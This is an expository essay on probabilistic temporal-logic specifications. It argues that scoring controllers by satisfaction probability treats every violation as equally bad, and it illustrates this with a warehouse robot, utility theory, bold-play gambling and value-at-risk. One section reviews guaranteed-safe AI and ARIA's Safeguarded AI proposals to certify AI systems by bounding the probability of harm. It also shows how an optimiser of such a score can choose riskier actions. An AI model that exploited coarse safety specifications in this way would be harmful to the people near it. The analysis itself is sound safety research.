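# When satisfaction probability hides attitudes to risk: treating every violation of a temporal-logic specification as the same failure

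## Traces, specifications and the probability of satisfaction

Engineers use temporal logic to specify what a system must do over time, for example that a lift must never move with its doors open, or that a server must eventually answer every request. A temporal-logic formula applies to a whole run of the system, and each run either satisfies it or violates it. If chance affects the system's behaviour, engineers can compute the probability that a run satisfies the formula. They use this satisfaction probability to score controllers, and sometimes to decide whether a machine is safe enough to switch on.

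A run either satisfies the specification or violates it, so a lapse that the system corrects within seconds lowers the satisfaction probability exactly as much as one that kills somebody. This is fine for reporting how often a system breaks a rule. But using the same number to measure how good the system is for the people around it means making assumptions about their preferences, especially about which gambles they would accept.

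### A robot beside a walkway

Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets from the shelves to a loading bay. Its aisle runs alongside a painted staff walkway, which the robot must not enter. Every five seconds, a log records which of five states the robot is in: it is in the aisle, has strayed into the walkway, has stalled there, has hit and injured someone there, or has docked at the bay. A trace is the sequence of states in one complete run. Traces are infinite by convention, so the trace of a run that ends at the bay repeats "docked" forever.

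Four kinds of trace will matter:

- **No entry.** The robot travels down the aisle and docks.
- **Brief entry.** It strays into the walkway, backs out at the next step, and docks.
- **Long blockage.** It strays, stalls across the walkway for twenty minutes, then frees itself and docks.
- **Collision.** It strays and injures someone, and the run stops there.

Assigning probabilities to traces requires a model of how the robot moves. The simplest is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function that gives the distribution over next states for every pair of state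 and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and sets of traces have definite probabilities.

Say the robot has two actions in the aisle. It can take a short route that hugs the walkway or a long one behind the shelves, with these (invented) probabilities at each step:

| Route | Still in the aisle | Docks | Strays into the walkway |
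| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0.9000 | 0.0980 | 0.0020 |
| Long | 0.9500 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |

### Formulas about a single trace

Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic (LTL) to verify programs. Its formulas combine simple facts about a state with a few operators that range over time. Here, "walkway" is true whenever the robot is in the walkway, whether moving, stalled or in a collision, and ¬ means "not".

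- **G ¬walkway** ("always"): the robot is outside the walkway at every step.
- **F docked** ("eventually"): the robot docks at some step, however late.
- **¬walkway U docked** ("until"): the robot docks at some step and is outside the walkway at every step before that.
- **F≤60 docked** (time-bounded "eventually"): the robot docks within 60 steps, which here means five minutes.

A robot that parks in the aisle forever satisfies G ¬walkway and fails the other three. For the four kinds of trace, assuming that nothing but a blockage makes the robot late, the verdicts are these:

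| Kind of trace | G ¬walkway | F docked | ¬walkway U docked | F≤60 docked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No entry | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| Brief entry | violates | satisfies | violates | satisfies |
| Long blockage | violates | satisfies | violates | violates |
| Collision | violates | violates | violates | violates |

The four verdicts together distinguish all four kinds of trace, so temporal logic can express the difference between a brief entry and a collision. The difference disappears when someone scores the robot by only one formula, such as G ¬walkway.

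G ¬walkway is also what logicians call a safety formula. Yang and colleagues explain that a trace satisfies such a formula only if every finite beginning of the trace is acceptable. One step into the walkway therefore violates the formula permanently, and the violation is the same whether a quick retreat or an injury follows.

### The P operator

LTL contains no probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) brings them in with an operator written P. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page from the manual of a program that checks probabilistic models, explains how to read it. The formula

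P≥0.99 [ G ¬walkway ]

is true in a state if the paths that start from that state satisfy G ¬walkway with probability at least 0.99. ("Path" is PRISM's word for a trace.)

The path formula inside the brackets is true or false of a single trace. The whole PCTL formula is true or false of a state, so a particular trace can't satisfy or violate it. A "violating trace" is therefore always one that violates the path formula, here G ¬walkway. The PCTL formula can be true of a robot that produces violating traces, provided they make up no more than one run in a hundred.

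For the robot the probability takes one line of algebra. Let x be the probability that a robot now in the aisle never enters the walkway. On the short route it stays in the aisle with probability 0.9 and faces the same prospect again, docks safely with probability 0.098, or strays and fails:

x = 0.9x + 0.098 × 1 + 0.002 × 0, so x = 0.098 / 0.1 = 0.98

The same calculation for the long route gives 0.0495 / 0.05 = 0.99. In the aisle, P≥0.99 [ G ¬walkway ] is therefore true if the robot always takes the long route and false if it always takes the short one. When an MDP's policy has not been fixed, PRISM counts a bound as met only if every policy meets it, so here the formula is false. A user can also ask for the probability, with P=? for a Markov chain, or with Pmin=? and Pmax=? for the lowest and highest values over all policies, which are 0.98 and 0.99 for this robot.

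The algebra contains no probabilities for what happens after the robot strays onto the walkway. On the short route, the satisfaction probability is 0.98 whether a robot that strays always backs out within five seconds or always runs somebody over. A second query on the same model can distinguish these cases. PRISM lets users divide one probability by another, and P=? [ F collision ] / P=? [ F walkway ] is the probability of a collision given that the robot enters the walkway.

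### Two yes-or-no steps

Yang and colleagues start from a very general idea of an objective: any (measurable) function κ that assigns a real number to each trace w. The value of a policy is the expected value of κ over the traces that the policy generates. In ordinary reinforcement learning κ adds up rewards along the trace and discounts the later ones. For an LTL objective, κ is an indicator. It equals 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it violates it, so that

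E[κ(w)] = 1 × P(w satisfies) + 0 × P(w violates) = P(w satisfies)

Satisfaction probability is therefore an expected score under a scoring rule with only two values. The rule could have more values. A κ that gave 1 to a run with no entry, 0.9 to a run with a brief entry and 0 to a run with a collision would also have a well-defined expected value.

A threshold adds a second yes-or-no step. The indicator labels each trace as satisfying or violating the specification, without recording how bad a violation is, and its expected value is the probability of satisfaction. The bound ≥0.99 then reduces that probability to pass or fail, which discards most of the information about how often violations happen. A robot that stays out of the walkway in 99.1% of runs passes along with one that does so in 99.999%, while a robot at 98.9% fails along with one at 10%.

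### Utility and the standard gamble

Whether 1 and 0 are the right scores for a given person depends on that person's preferences, which decision theory standardly represents with utilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the scale and zero point of these utilities are arbitrary, as with temperatures, so one may give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0.

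The standard gamble finds the utilities of outcomes between the best and the worst. Suppose the warehouse manager ranks a run with no entry best and a collision worst. To find her utility for a brief entry, we offer her a choice between a brief entry for certain and a lottery that yields no entry with probability p and a collision with probability 1 − p. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the brief entry when p is low. Her utility for a brief entry is the p at which she is indifferent. If she will risk a collision to avoid a brief entry only when the chance of collision is below one in ten thousand, that utility is 0.9999. If the threshold for a long blockage is one in a hundred, its utility is 0.99. The severity of a violation is the utility it loses compared with a satisfying run, so it is 0.0001 for the brief entry, 0.01 for the blockage and 1 for the collision.

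The same numbers reflect her attitude to risk, meaning how she ranks gambles against sure outcomes. For example, she might be offered a choice between a certain ten-minute blockage and a coin toss between no blockage and a twenty-minute one. The expected delay is the same. If she prefers the certain ten minutes, she is risk-averse about delay, and her utility falls faster as the delay grows. If she prefers the toss, she is risk-seeking.

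Using the 0/1 indicator as the manager's utility produces the binary collapse, in which every violating trace gets one utility and every satisfying trace another. The ten-minute and twenty-minute blockages both score 0, so the coin toss is preferred to the ten-minute blockage by 0.5 to 0. It is still preferred if a collision replaces the twenty-minute blockage. Even a lottery with a 1% chance of no entry and a 99% chance of a collision ranks above a certain brief entry, because 0.01 is more than 0, though no sane manager would choose it. The collapse does no harm where all violations are equally bad, or where every available option produces the same mix of them, but somebody has to check whether either condition holds in the particular case.

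### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

This matters beyond debugging controllers because there is a serious proposal to make probabilities of this kind the test that powerful AI systems must pass. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, a sound bound counts as level 9. PCTL is one of the languages the paper suggests for specifications.

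One reason to require a world model, rather than just observe the system and count outcomes, is that rare transitions are hard to observe. If the robot strays with probability one in a million per step, the chance of seeing it stray in a thousand steps is less than 0.1%. Yang and colleagues formalized this intuition by proving that, for any LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide, such as G ¬walkway, no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment. Further assumptions about the environment can restore a guarantee, and a world model supplies such assumptions in a form that people can inspect.

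Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition is similar to the robot example. A specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the system qualifies if the verified value lies in some permissible set. This is more general than a satisfaction probability, since the value could come from a graded score. They explicitly allow bounded reward functions and rule out only unbounded ones, on the grounds that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have nothing to gain by optimising harder. This is a good argument for a ceiling on the score, but it doesn't require the score to have only two values. They also mention societal risk curves, which distinguish small harms from large ones by limiting how often adverse events of a given magnitude may occur per year.

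Their tentative definition of harm works in the opposite direction, turning graded utilities into a yes-or-no judgment. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. An event causes harm if its outcome has a utility below a default value and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built a £59 million programme around these ideas. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) contains an example specification in symbols. For each way the unknowns might turn out, the specification compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI controller in charge and one with a controller that does nothing. It checks whether anyone is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The expected value of that yes-or-no answer must be below 10⁻⁴. The formula treats one victim the same as a hundred, and a bruise the same as a death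 if the predicate "Harmed" covers both.

A revised version of the thesis keeps this structure. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) describes an evaluator that checks whether each trajectory is unsafe, and wants a guarantee that at most p% of trajectories are unsafe across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. The example predicate is now "Injured", and he points readers to work by Joseph Halpern and others on quantifying harm, so he did consider severity. But the original thesis has a gap. ARIA wanted its deployment decisions to use the proven bounds to ensure that benefits exceed risks "in expectation", which a bound on the probability of harm cannot do unless someone also supplies the size of the harm.

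The programme has since changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that he now wanted a general toolkit for mathematical assurance instead of one aimed narrowly at controlling physical systems. ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis by Ammann, who now directs the programme, replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026. It puts cybersecurity first and plans for the programme to end in late 2027. But specifications are still to be probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, and the example is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Ammann also wants bargaining methods for stakeholders whose attitudes to risk differ.

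The open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page is for security-critical software whose key properties come with machine-checked proofs. Treating all violations alike matters less there, because a proof that rules out every violation under the stated assumptions leaves no violating traces to rank. It matters where some probability of violation remains, as it usually does with robots, power grids and medical devices, and ARIA still funds theory for such cases. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists as active a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. In the simplest case, such a certificate is a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 in every bad state and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next before a bad state occurs. Its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. For the robot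 on the short route, the function can be 0.02 in the aisle, 0 when docked and 1 anywhere in the walkway. The proof is easy to check (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.02), but the function has the same value for a stalled robot and an injured person.

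## What a yes-or-no utility assumes about preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines a person's utilities except for their scale and zero point. If there are only two possible outcomes, those two arbitrary choices are all there is. Suppose someone gives the good outcome utility b and the bad one utility a, with b greater than a. The expected utility of any lottery between them is

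E[u] = a + (b − a) × P(good)

When a lottery has only two possible outcomes, its expected utility rises with the probability of the better one, whatever utilities the two are assigned. A cautious person and a reckless one therefore rank all such lotteries in the same way. Their attitudes to risk show only when there is a third outcome between the two, because only then can they compare getting that outcome for certain with gambling on the other two.

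Experimental economists have used lotteries with only two prizes to avoid assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. In an early study of bargaining, Nydegger and Owen treated the money their subjects bargained over as if it were utility, which is right only if people are neutral about financial risk. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, instead had players bargain over lottery tickets that set each player's chance of winning a large prize rather than a small one. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of the large prize, and so a utility of 0.4, however they felt about gambling with money.

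The method works because the experimenters reduced the outcomes to two, with no intermediate prize. A temporal-logic specification, however, leaves all the outcomes in place and groups several of them under one label. The decision to give every outcome under that label the same utility expresses the attitude to risk.

Under standard decision theory, a modeler should not merge outcomes that people value differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Leonard Savage's version requires the description of an outcome to include everything that matters to its value. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse for someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather. Similarly, "the robot enters the walkway" omits what the robot does next, which affects how bad the outcome is for the warehouse manager.

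### Frequency times severity

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory allows coarse descriptions of outcomes. The value of "the robot violates the specification" is the average value of the different ways this could happen, each weighted by its probability given that a violation occurs. Those probabilities depend on the controller's policy, so the value of a violation does too.

For now, give every satisfying run utility 1 and every violating run utility 1 minus its severity. Let p be the probability of a violation and s the mean severity of the violations that the policy produces. Then

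E[u] = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − s) = 1 − p·s

If s equals 1 for every policy, this formula reduces to the satisfaction probability, 1 − p. The expected loss, p·s, is the "probability times consequence" of risk analysis, with the consequence measured in utility.

The warehouse robot could follow either of two policies. Policy A keeps it out of the walkway in 96% of runs, and in the other 4% it enters briefly and backs out. Policy B keeps it out in 98% of runs and injures someone in the other 2%. The manager's utility for a brief entry was 0.9999. A case more favorable to satisfaction probability is a stakeholder who minds brief entries a thousand times as much and gives them 0.9, perhaps because each one stops work for an incident report. An injury has utility 0.

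| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Violation probability p | Mean severity s | Expected utility 1 − p·s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.996 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |

B has the higher satisfaction probability, but A has the higher expected utility. In a thousand runs, A produces about forty brief entries into the walkway, and B produces about twenty injuries. A regulator who required P≥0.97 [ G ¬walkway ] would approve B and reject A.

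In general, suppose B violates the specification less often than A, so that satisfaction probability favours B. Expected utility favours A exactly when p_A·s_A is less than p_B·s_B, or equivalently when

s_B / s_A > p_A / p_B

The ranking reverses if B's violations are worse than A's by a larger factor than A's are more frequent. Here it reverses, because B's violations are ten times as bad as A's and A's are twice as frequent as B's. This stakeholder would be right to prefer policy A even if the robot entered the walkway in almost 20% of runs under it.

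We can usually apply the condition without knowing precise utilities. If the severity of an injury stays at 1 and the severity of a brief entry is x, A is better when 0.04x is less than 0.02, which means x is below 0.5. So B is the right choice only for someone who would rather toss a coin, with an injury on tails, than accept a brief entry for certain, and a warehouse operator is unlikely to have that preference.

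The same inequality gives a condition under which satisfaction probability ranks two policies correctly. If the worst violation is M times as severe as the mildest, then a policy that violates the specification at most 1/M as often as another is at least as good, whatever mix of violations each produces. For the stakeholder above, M is 10, so a tenfold reduction in violations always counts as an improvement. For the manager, M is 10,000, and few pairs of controllers have violation rates that far apart.

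### When merging violations does no harm

Some people may be indifferent among all the violations. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) studies group decisions among people who divide outcomes into good and bad and make no finer distinctions. For such people the probability of a good outcome is a correct utility function. But this indifference is an assumption about people, and writing a specification doesn't make it true of them.

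The assumption that all violations are equally bad is roughly true in some engineering cases. If a spacecraft's only antenna never unfolds, the mission is lost, and it hardly matters how the motor failed. Keeping a signing key secret looks similar, though a leak in ten years is better than a leak tomorrow.

Merging is also harmless if every available policy has the same mean severity. Expected utility is then 1 − p·s with a common s, so ranking by p is correct for anyone who dislikes violations at all. The robot's short and long routes, with satisfaction probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, could be such a case if the route affects only how often the robot strays, while the same braking software and foot traffic determine how severe each violation is. If the long route passes the walkway at a blind corner, its violations may be worse, but they would have to be more than twice as severe on average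 as the short route's to reverse the ranking.

Satisfaction probability can rank two policies correctly even if their violations differ in severity, as long as the policy with fewer violations doesn't have worse ones. But violations can easily become more severe as they become less frequent. A robot that drives faster spends less time beside the walkway, so it may stray less often, but it also hits harder. When engineers optimise a controller for satisfaction probability alone, nothing in the objective keeps the remaining violations mild.

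Even a common s can be ignored only when the policies differ in nothing else that matters. Suppose the long route adds a minute to every trip. Raising the satisfaction probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth 0.01·s. If every violation injures someone, that is as good as removing a one-in-a-hundred chance of injury, but if every violation is a brief entry and the manager's utilities apply, it is as good as removing a one-in-a-million chance. She can't decide whether the safer route is worth the extra minute without knowing which case is closer to the truth.

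### Risk attitudes on either side of a limit

A brief entry and an injury differ in kind, but many violations differ only in degree. Suppose the specification is that the robot must never block the walkway for more than ten minutes. The 0/1 utility is then a step. Any blockage of up to ten minutes scores 1 and any longer one scores 0. Here is how it ranks a certain blockage against a coin toss with the same average length:

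| Certain blockage | Coin toss between | Utility of certain blockage | Expected utility of toss | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 2 and 6 minutes | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 9 minutes | 6 and 12 minutes | 1 | 0.5 | certain blockage |
| 11 minutes | 8 and 14 minutes | 0 | 0.5 | toss |
| 40 minutes | 20 and 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | neither |

Someone with this utility is risk-averse just inside the limit, risk-seeking just outside it, and indifferent to risk far from it. ("Far" means that neither side of the gamble crosses the limit.)

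The step utility also implies extreme attitudes to risk near the limit. A guaranteed blockage of 9.9 minutes ranks above a 99% chance of no blockage with a 1% chance of 10.1 minutes. Any chance of passing ranks above a guaranteed violation, which is why the 0/1 score ranked a probable collision above a guaranteed brief entry. These rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which don't restrict the shape of a utility function. The step therefore represents coherent preferences, but hardly anyone who has to use the walkway has them.

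People sometimes behave a little as if their utility were yes-or-no. Alaoui and Penta (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure*, give the examples of a student who takes a risky resit when they will probably fail, and a salesperson who gambles when just short of a bonus. Reaching the threshold makes a real difference to both, because the student passes and the salesperson gets the bonus.

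Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, model such preferences by adding the overall probabilities of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility. They show that this is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the threshold. The model would suit a manager who pays a fine for any blockage over ten minutes. Her utility drops at the limit, but she still prefers a blockage of eleven minutes to one of an hour. A yes-or-no utility captures the drop but not this preference.

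A yes-or-no utility assumes that stakeholders' utility jumps between violating and satisfying the specification, which needs evidence. Researchers often assume a similar jump in people's utility for money at zero, between losing and winning. In *No aspiration to win*, Diecidue, Levy and Ven (2015) tested for that jump in two experiments and found no support for it. If utility doesn't reliably jump at zero, an engineer shouldn't take for granted that it jumps at the boundary a specification sets.

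### Random limits

The probability of passing a test can sometimes represent graded preferences. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) proved that every expected utility of the usual kind can be read as the probability of doing at least as well as a random benchmark. This result is the best defence of satisfaction probability, and its proof is short.

Scale the utilities so that the worst outcome has 0 and the best has 1. The utility function U now rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, which is also how the cumulative distribution function of a random variable behaves. So we can invent a random benchmark V, independent of the policy, for which the probability that V is no better than x equals U(x). If X is the outcome that the policy produces, then

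E[U(X)] = Σ U(x) × P(X = x) = Σ P(V ≤ x) × P(X = x) = P(X ≥ V)

where the sums run over the possible outcomes x, and the last step uses the independence of V and X.

For the robot, the benchmark amounts to a specification picked at random. The stakeholder in the A and B example has utilities of 0 for an injury, 0.9 for a brief entry and 1 for no entry. Her benchmark is therefore the strict G ¬walkway with probability 0.1 and the lenient G ¬collision ("no injury") with probability 0.9. A brief entry passes only the lenient one, so it passes with probability 0.9, which is its utility. The two policies get their old scores back:

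| Policy | Probability of satisfying G ¬walkway (weight 0.1) | Probability of satisfying G ¬collision (weight 0.9) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.96 | 1 | 0.996 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, derived the same result from Savage's axioms, where the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. They conclude that nobody can tell whether someone who obeys the axioms is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They add that government contractors often must meet exact specifications, while commercial firms usually face uncertain customer requirements. A single temporal-logic formula suits the contractor, but using it as the utility of everyone near the robot treats their requirements as equally exact.

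The benchmark's distribution determines the attitude to risk. In the blockage example, suppose that blockages last at most twenty minutes and that the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twenty minutes. A blockage of d minutes then passes with probability 1 − d/20. A certain ten-minute blockage and a coin toss between zero and twenty minutes both score 0.5, so the manager is risk-neutral about delay. If longer limits are more likely, so that a blockage of d minutes passes with probability 1 − (d/20)², the certain ten minutes scores 0.75 and the coin toss still scores 0.5, so the manager is risk-averse. This fits Castagnoli and Li Calzi's general account of risk aversion, in which the person's benchmark is pessimistic and its most likely values are poor outcomes.

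Bordley and LiCalzi show that an uncertain target whose likely values cluster around one point makes people risk-averse about outcomes better than that point and risk-seeking about worse ones. As the cluster narrows to a single value, the utility becomes a step function. The problem with reducing outcomes to pass or fail is that it assumes this limiting case, though scoring by the probability of passing is fine in itself.

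This suggests a repair. Sort the possible runs into classes from worst to best, write one specification for each boundary between neighbouring classes, and give it a weight equal to the utility gained by crossing that boundary. With the manager's original utilities (0 for a collision, 0.99 for a long blockage, 0.9999 for a brief entry and 1 for no entry), and if we count any stall as a long blockage, the set looks like this:

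| Specification | Runs that satisfy it | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G ¬collision | all but collisions | 0.99 |
| G ¬(collision or stalled) | brief entry, no entry | 0.0099 |
| G ¬walkway | no entry | 0.0001 |

Her expected utility is the weighted sum of the three satisfaction probabilities. It is 0.999996 for policy A and 0.98 for policy B. Reporting only the probability of G ¬walkway gives that formula all the weight, although its weight in her utility is 0.0001.

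The extra computation is small, since a program such as PRISM can find each probability with a separate query. If a verifier proves that the three violation probabilities are at most q₁, q₂ and q₃, then expected utility is at least 1 minus the weighted sum of the q's. The total stays between 0 and 1, so it would also fit Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a specification. Because the terms are added, an improvement on one formula can make up for a decline on another, which separate limits for each severity class would not allow.

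Some comparisons don't need weights. Castagnoli and Li Calzi relate their benchmark to a standard result, stochastic dominance. One option has at least as high a probability as another of reaching every threshold if and only if it has at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function. An engineer could therefore publish the three probabilities without the weights. If one controller does at least as well on all three, everyone who ranks the four kinds of run in the manager's order can agree that it is at least as good. Neither A nor B does at least as well on all three, because A has a lower probability of satisfying G ¬walkway (0.96 against 0.98) and a higher probability on the other two (1 against 0.98), so the choice between them depends on someone's preferences.

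If the test fails, someone must supply the weights, which contain exactly the same information as the utilities. Bordley and LiCalzi hope that people will find targets easier to discuss than utilities, and that groups will argue about them more productively. They give reasons but report no experiment.

Treating the weights as beliefs about which specification is correct makes sense if, say, a regulator hasn't yet decided whether brief entries count as incidents. It doesn't fit the manager, who knows that brief entries are slightly bad. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the benchmark and admit that none fully convinces them. But the arithmetic works just as well if the weights don't represent beliefs or anything else.

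The weights must stay the same for every policy, because the theorem holds only if the benchmark is independent of the options. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that people raise their target when they have a promising option and lower it when they have a poor one. A team does the same if it relaxes the specification after seeing its favourite controller fail. The resulting scores no longer come from one utility function, and comparing them can favour the worse controller.

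Sometimes there is a good reason for the standard to vary. For example, entering the walkway at shift change is worse than entering it at night, when it's empty. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) covers such cases with a benchmark that may depend on the state of the world. Utility then varies with the state, and ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the benchmark is independent of the state. For the robot, it is simpler to write one specification for entering the walkway while people are present and another for entering while it is empty.

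### Near misses

The formula 1 − p·s assumes that all satisfying runs are equally good. They usually aren't. A robot that brakes a centimetre short of the walkway satisfies G ¬walkway just as fully as one that passes two metres away, and so does a robot that never leaves the aisle. If n is the mean utility lost in satisfying runs, compared with the best possible run, the full formula is

E[u] = 1 − p·s − (1 − p)·n

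Suppose policy C satisfies the specification with probability 0.99, and its violations are all brief entries. In half of its satisfying runs, it brakes so close to the line that people on the walkway jump aside, which lowers the utility of each such run by 0.02. If a brief entry has a severity of 0.1, as it did for the earlier stakeholder, C's expected utility is 1 − 0.001 − 0.0099 = 0.9891. If policy A has no near misses, its expected utility is still higher, at 0.996, even though C has fewer violations and they are no worse than A's.

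A near miss that nobody notices may not reduce utility, but it can still be important evidence. If the robot stops close to the line more often than the model predicts, the model's estimate of p is probably too low. The fix is to revise the model and keep the utilities unchanged.

When near misses do bother people, the weighted set can include a stricter specification than the original, such as requiring the robot to always stay at least half a metre from the walkway. For this stakeholder, the weights become 0.9 for avoiding injury, 0.08 for staying out of the walkway and 0.02 for keeping the half-metre margin. Policy C satisfies the three formulas with probabilities 1, 0.99 and 0.495, so its weighted sum is again 0.9891.

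## How a controller that maximises satisfaction probability behaves

The comparisons so far involved two or three given policies, but an optimiser searches all the policies a system could follow and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is satisfaction probability, the optimiser will choose a policy that makes violations slightly rarer even if it also makes them much worse. Satisfaction probability also provides no basis for choosing what the system should do after a violation.

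### Gambling near the limit

Suppose a self-driving vehicle must always stay at least one metre away from other road users, and a cyclist swerves towards it. If the vehicle brakes, it will certainly pass the cyclist at 0.8 metres, without contact. If it accelerates, it keeps the full metre with probability 0.3 and hits the cyclist with probability 0.7. Let keeping the full metre have utility 1, passing at 0.8 metres 0.9, and a collision 0.

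| Action | Outcome | Satisfaction probability | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | close pass for certain | 0 | 0.9 |
| Accelerate | clear pass (0.3) or collision (0.7) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A controller that maximises satisfaction probability accelerates, while one that maximises expected utility brakes. Accelerating is right only for someone who assigns the close pass a utility below 0.3. The first controller treats every violation as the same failure, so it would accelerate however small the chance of getting clear. The second would accelerate only if that chance exceeded 0.9.

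Such situations are rare, so they barely change the overall satisfaction probability, but the more dangerous response gets the higher score. Suppose the vehicle meets a swerving cyclist once in 10,000 trips and otherwise always keeps its distance. Over a million trips, braking leads to about 100 close passes and no collisions, for a satisfaction probability of 0.9999. Accelerating leads to about 70 collisions and a satisfaction probability of 0.99993. A verifier could prove both numbers correct, and a regulator who compared them would choose the vehicle that accelerates. The world model in this example is already perfect, so improving it wouldn't correct the controller's behaviour.

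Leonard Savage and Lester Dubins studied gamblers in the same position. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their theory using a game called red and black. A gambler bets at even stakes and wins each game with probability p. She continues until she reaches a fixed target or loses everything. In timid play she stakes £1 each time. In bold play she stakes her whole fortune, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

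On an American roulette wheel, red comes up with probability 18/38, about 0.474. Suppose the gambler has £50 and needs £100. Bold play means a single bet on red, so it succeeds with probability 0.474. For timid play, with q = 1 − p, the probability of success is

((q/p)⁵⁰ − 1) / ((q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.005

Each bet loses 5.3% of the stake on average. Timid play takes about 940 bets of £1, so it stakes far more in total than a single bet of £50 and loses more on average. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when p is at most a half.

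The proof checks that no single departure from bold play helps. Let V(x) be the probability that bold play succeeds from a fortune of x. If

p × V(x + y) + q × V(x − y) ≤ V(x)

for every fortune x and every permitted stake y, then bold play is optimal. For instance, the gambler might stake only £25 of her £50 and play boldly afterwards. Bold play succeeds with probability 0.723 from £75 and 0.224 from £25, so her chance of reaching £100 would be 0.461, a little worse than 0.474.

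Braking is like keeping the £50, which anyone risk-neutral or risk-averse about money would do. The gambler bets because, for her purposes, £50 is worth no more than nothing.

Aiming for a target can also favour caution. Siegrist shows that timid play is optimal when p is at least a half and there is a minimum bet. A robot that is well inside its limits and can stay there with small corrections is like a gambler with favourable odds, so maximising satisfaction probability will usually make it cautious. It starts to gamble when cautious actions are likely to fail. The exact rule of staking everything is less important, because infinitely many other strategies do as well as bold play in the unfair game, and *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play is not necessarily optimal under some house limits on stakes.

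### Larger losses in the worst cases

Engineers often maximise something else, such as speed, and use satisfaction probability only as a constraint. The robot must deliver as many pallets as possible, say, subject to P≥0.99 [ G ¬walkway ]. Banks have long worked under limits of this form, which they express as value-at-risk (VaR). In Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of control methods, the VaR of a random loss Z at level α is the smallest number z for which

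P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

"The 1% VaR is at most z" means that the loss stays within z with probability at least 0.99. If z is the loss threshold in a specification, a PCTL bound is a limit on VaR.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is, roughly, the average loss in the worst α of cases:

CVaR = VaR + E[max(Z − VaR, 0)] / α

Imagine two robots that leave the walkway clear in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, the first robot blocks it for 11 minutes and the second for 60 minutes. Both have a 1% VaR of zero, but their CVaRs are 11 and 60 minutes.

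Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who maximises the expected utility of wealth on a fixed future date, subject to a VaR limit. The limit requires that the probability of wealth falling below some floor on that date not exceed α. Unlike the vehicle's controller, this investor is risk-averse and minds large losses more than small ones. Even so, the limit makes the investor's losses in the worst states of the world larger than they would be without it.

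An example with invented prices shows why. An investor with £100 and logarithmic utility can buy claims that pay £1 only if next year is good, only if it is poor, or only if it is terrible. Poor and terrible years are equally likely, but a claim on a terrible year costs more because everyone is short of money then. The last three columns show the wealth the investor chooses for each kind of year.

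| Year | Probability | Price now of £1 then | No limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.8 | 67.5p | £118.52 | £116.87 | £112.22 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 12.5p | £80.00 | £90.00 | £90.00 |
| Terrible | 0.1 | 20p | £50.00 | £49.31 | £65.00 |

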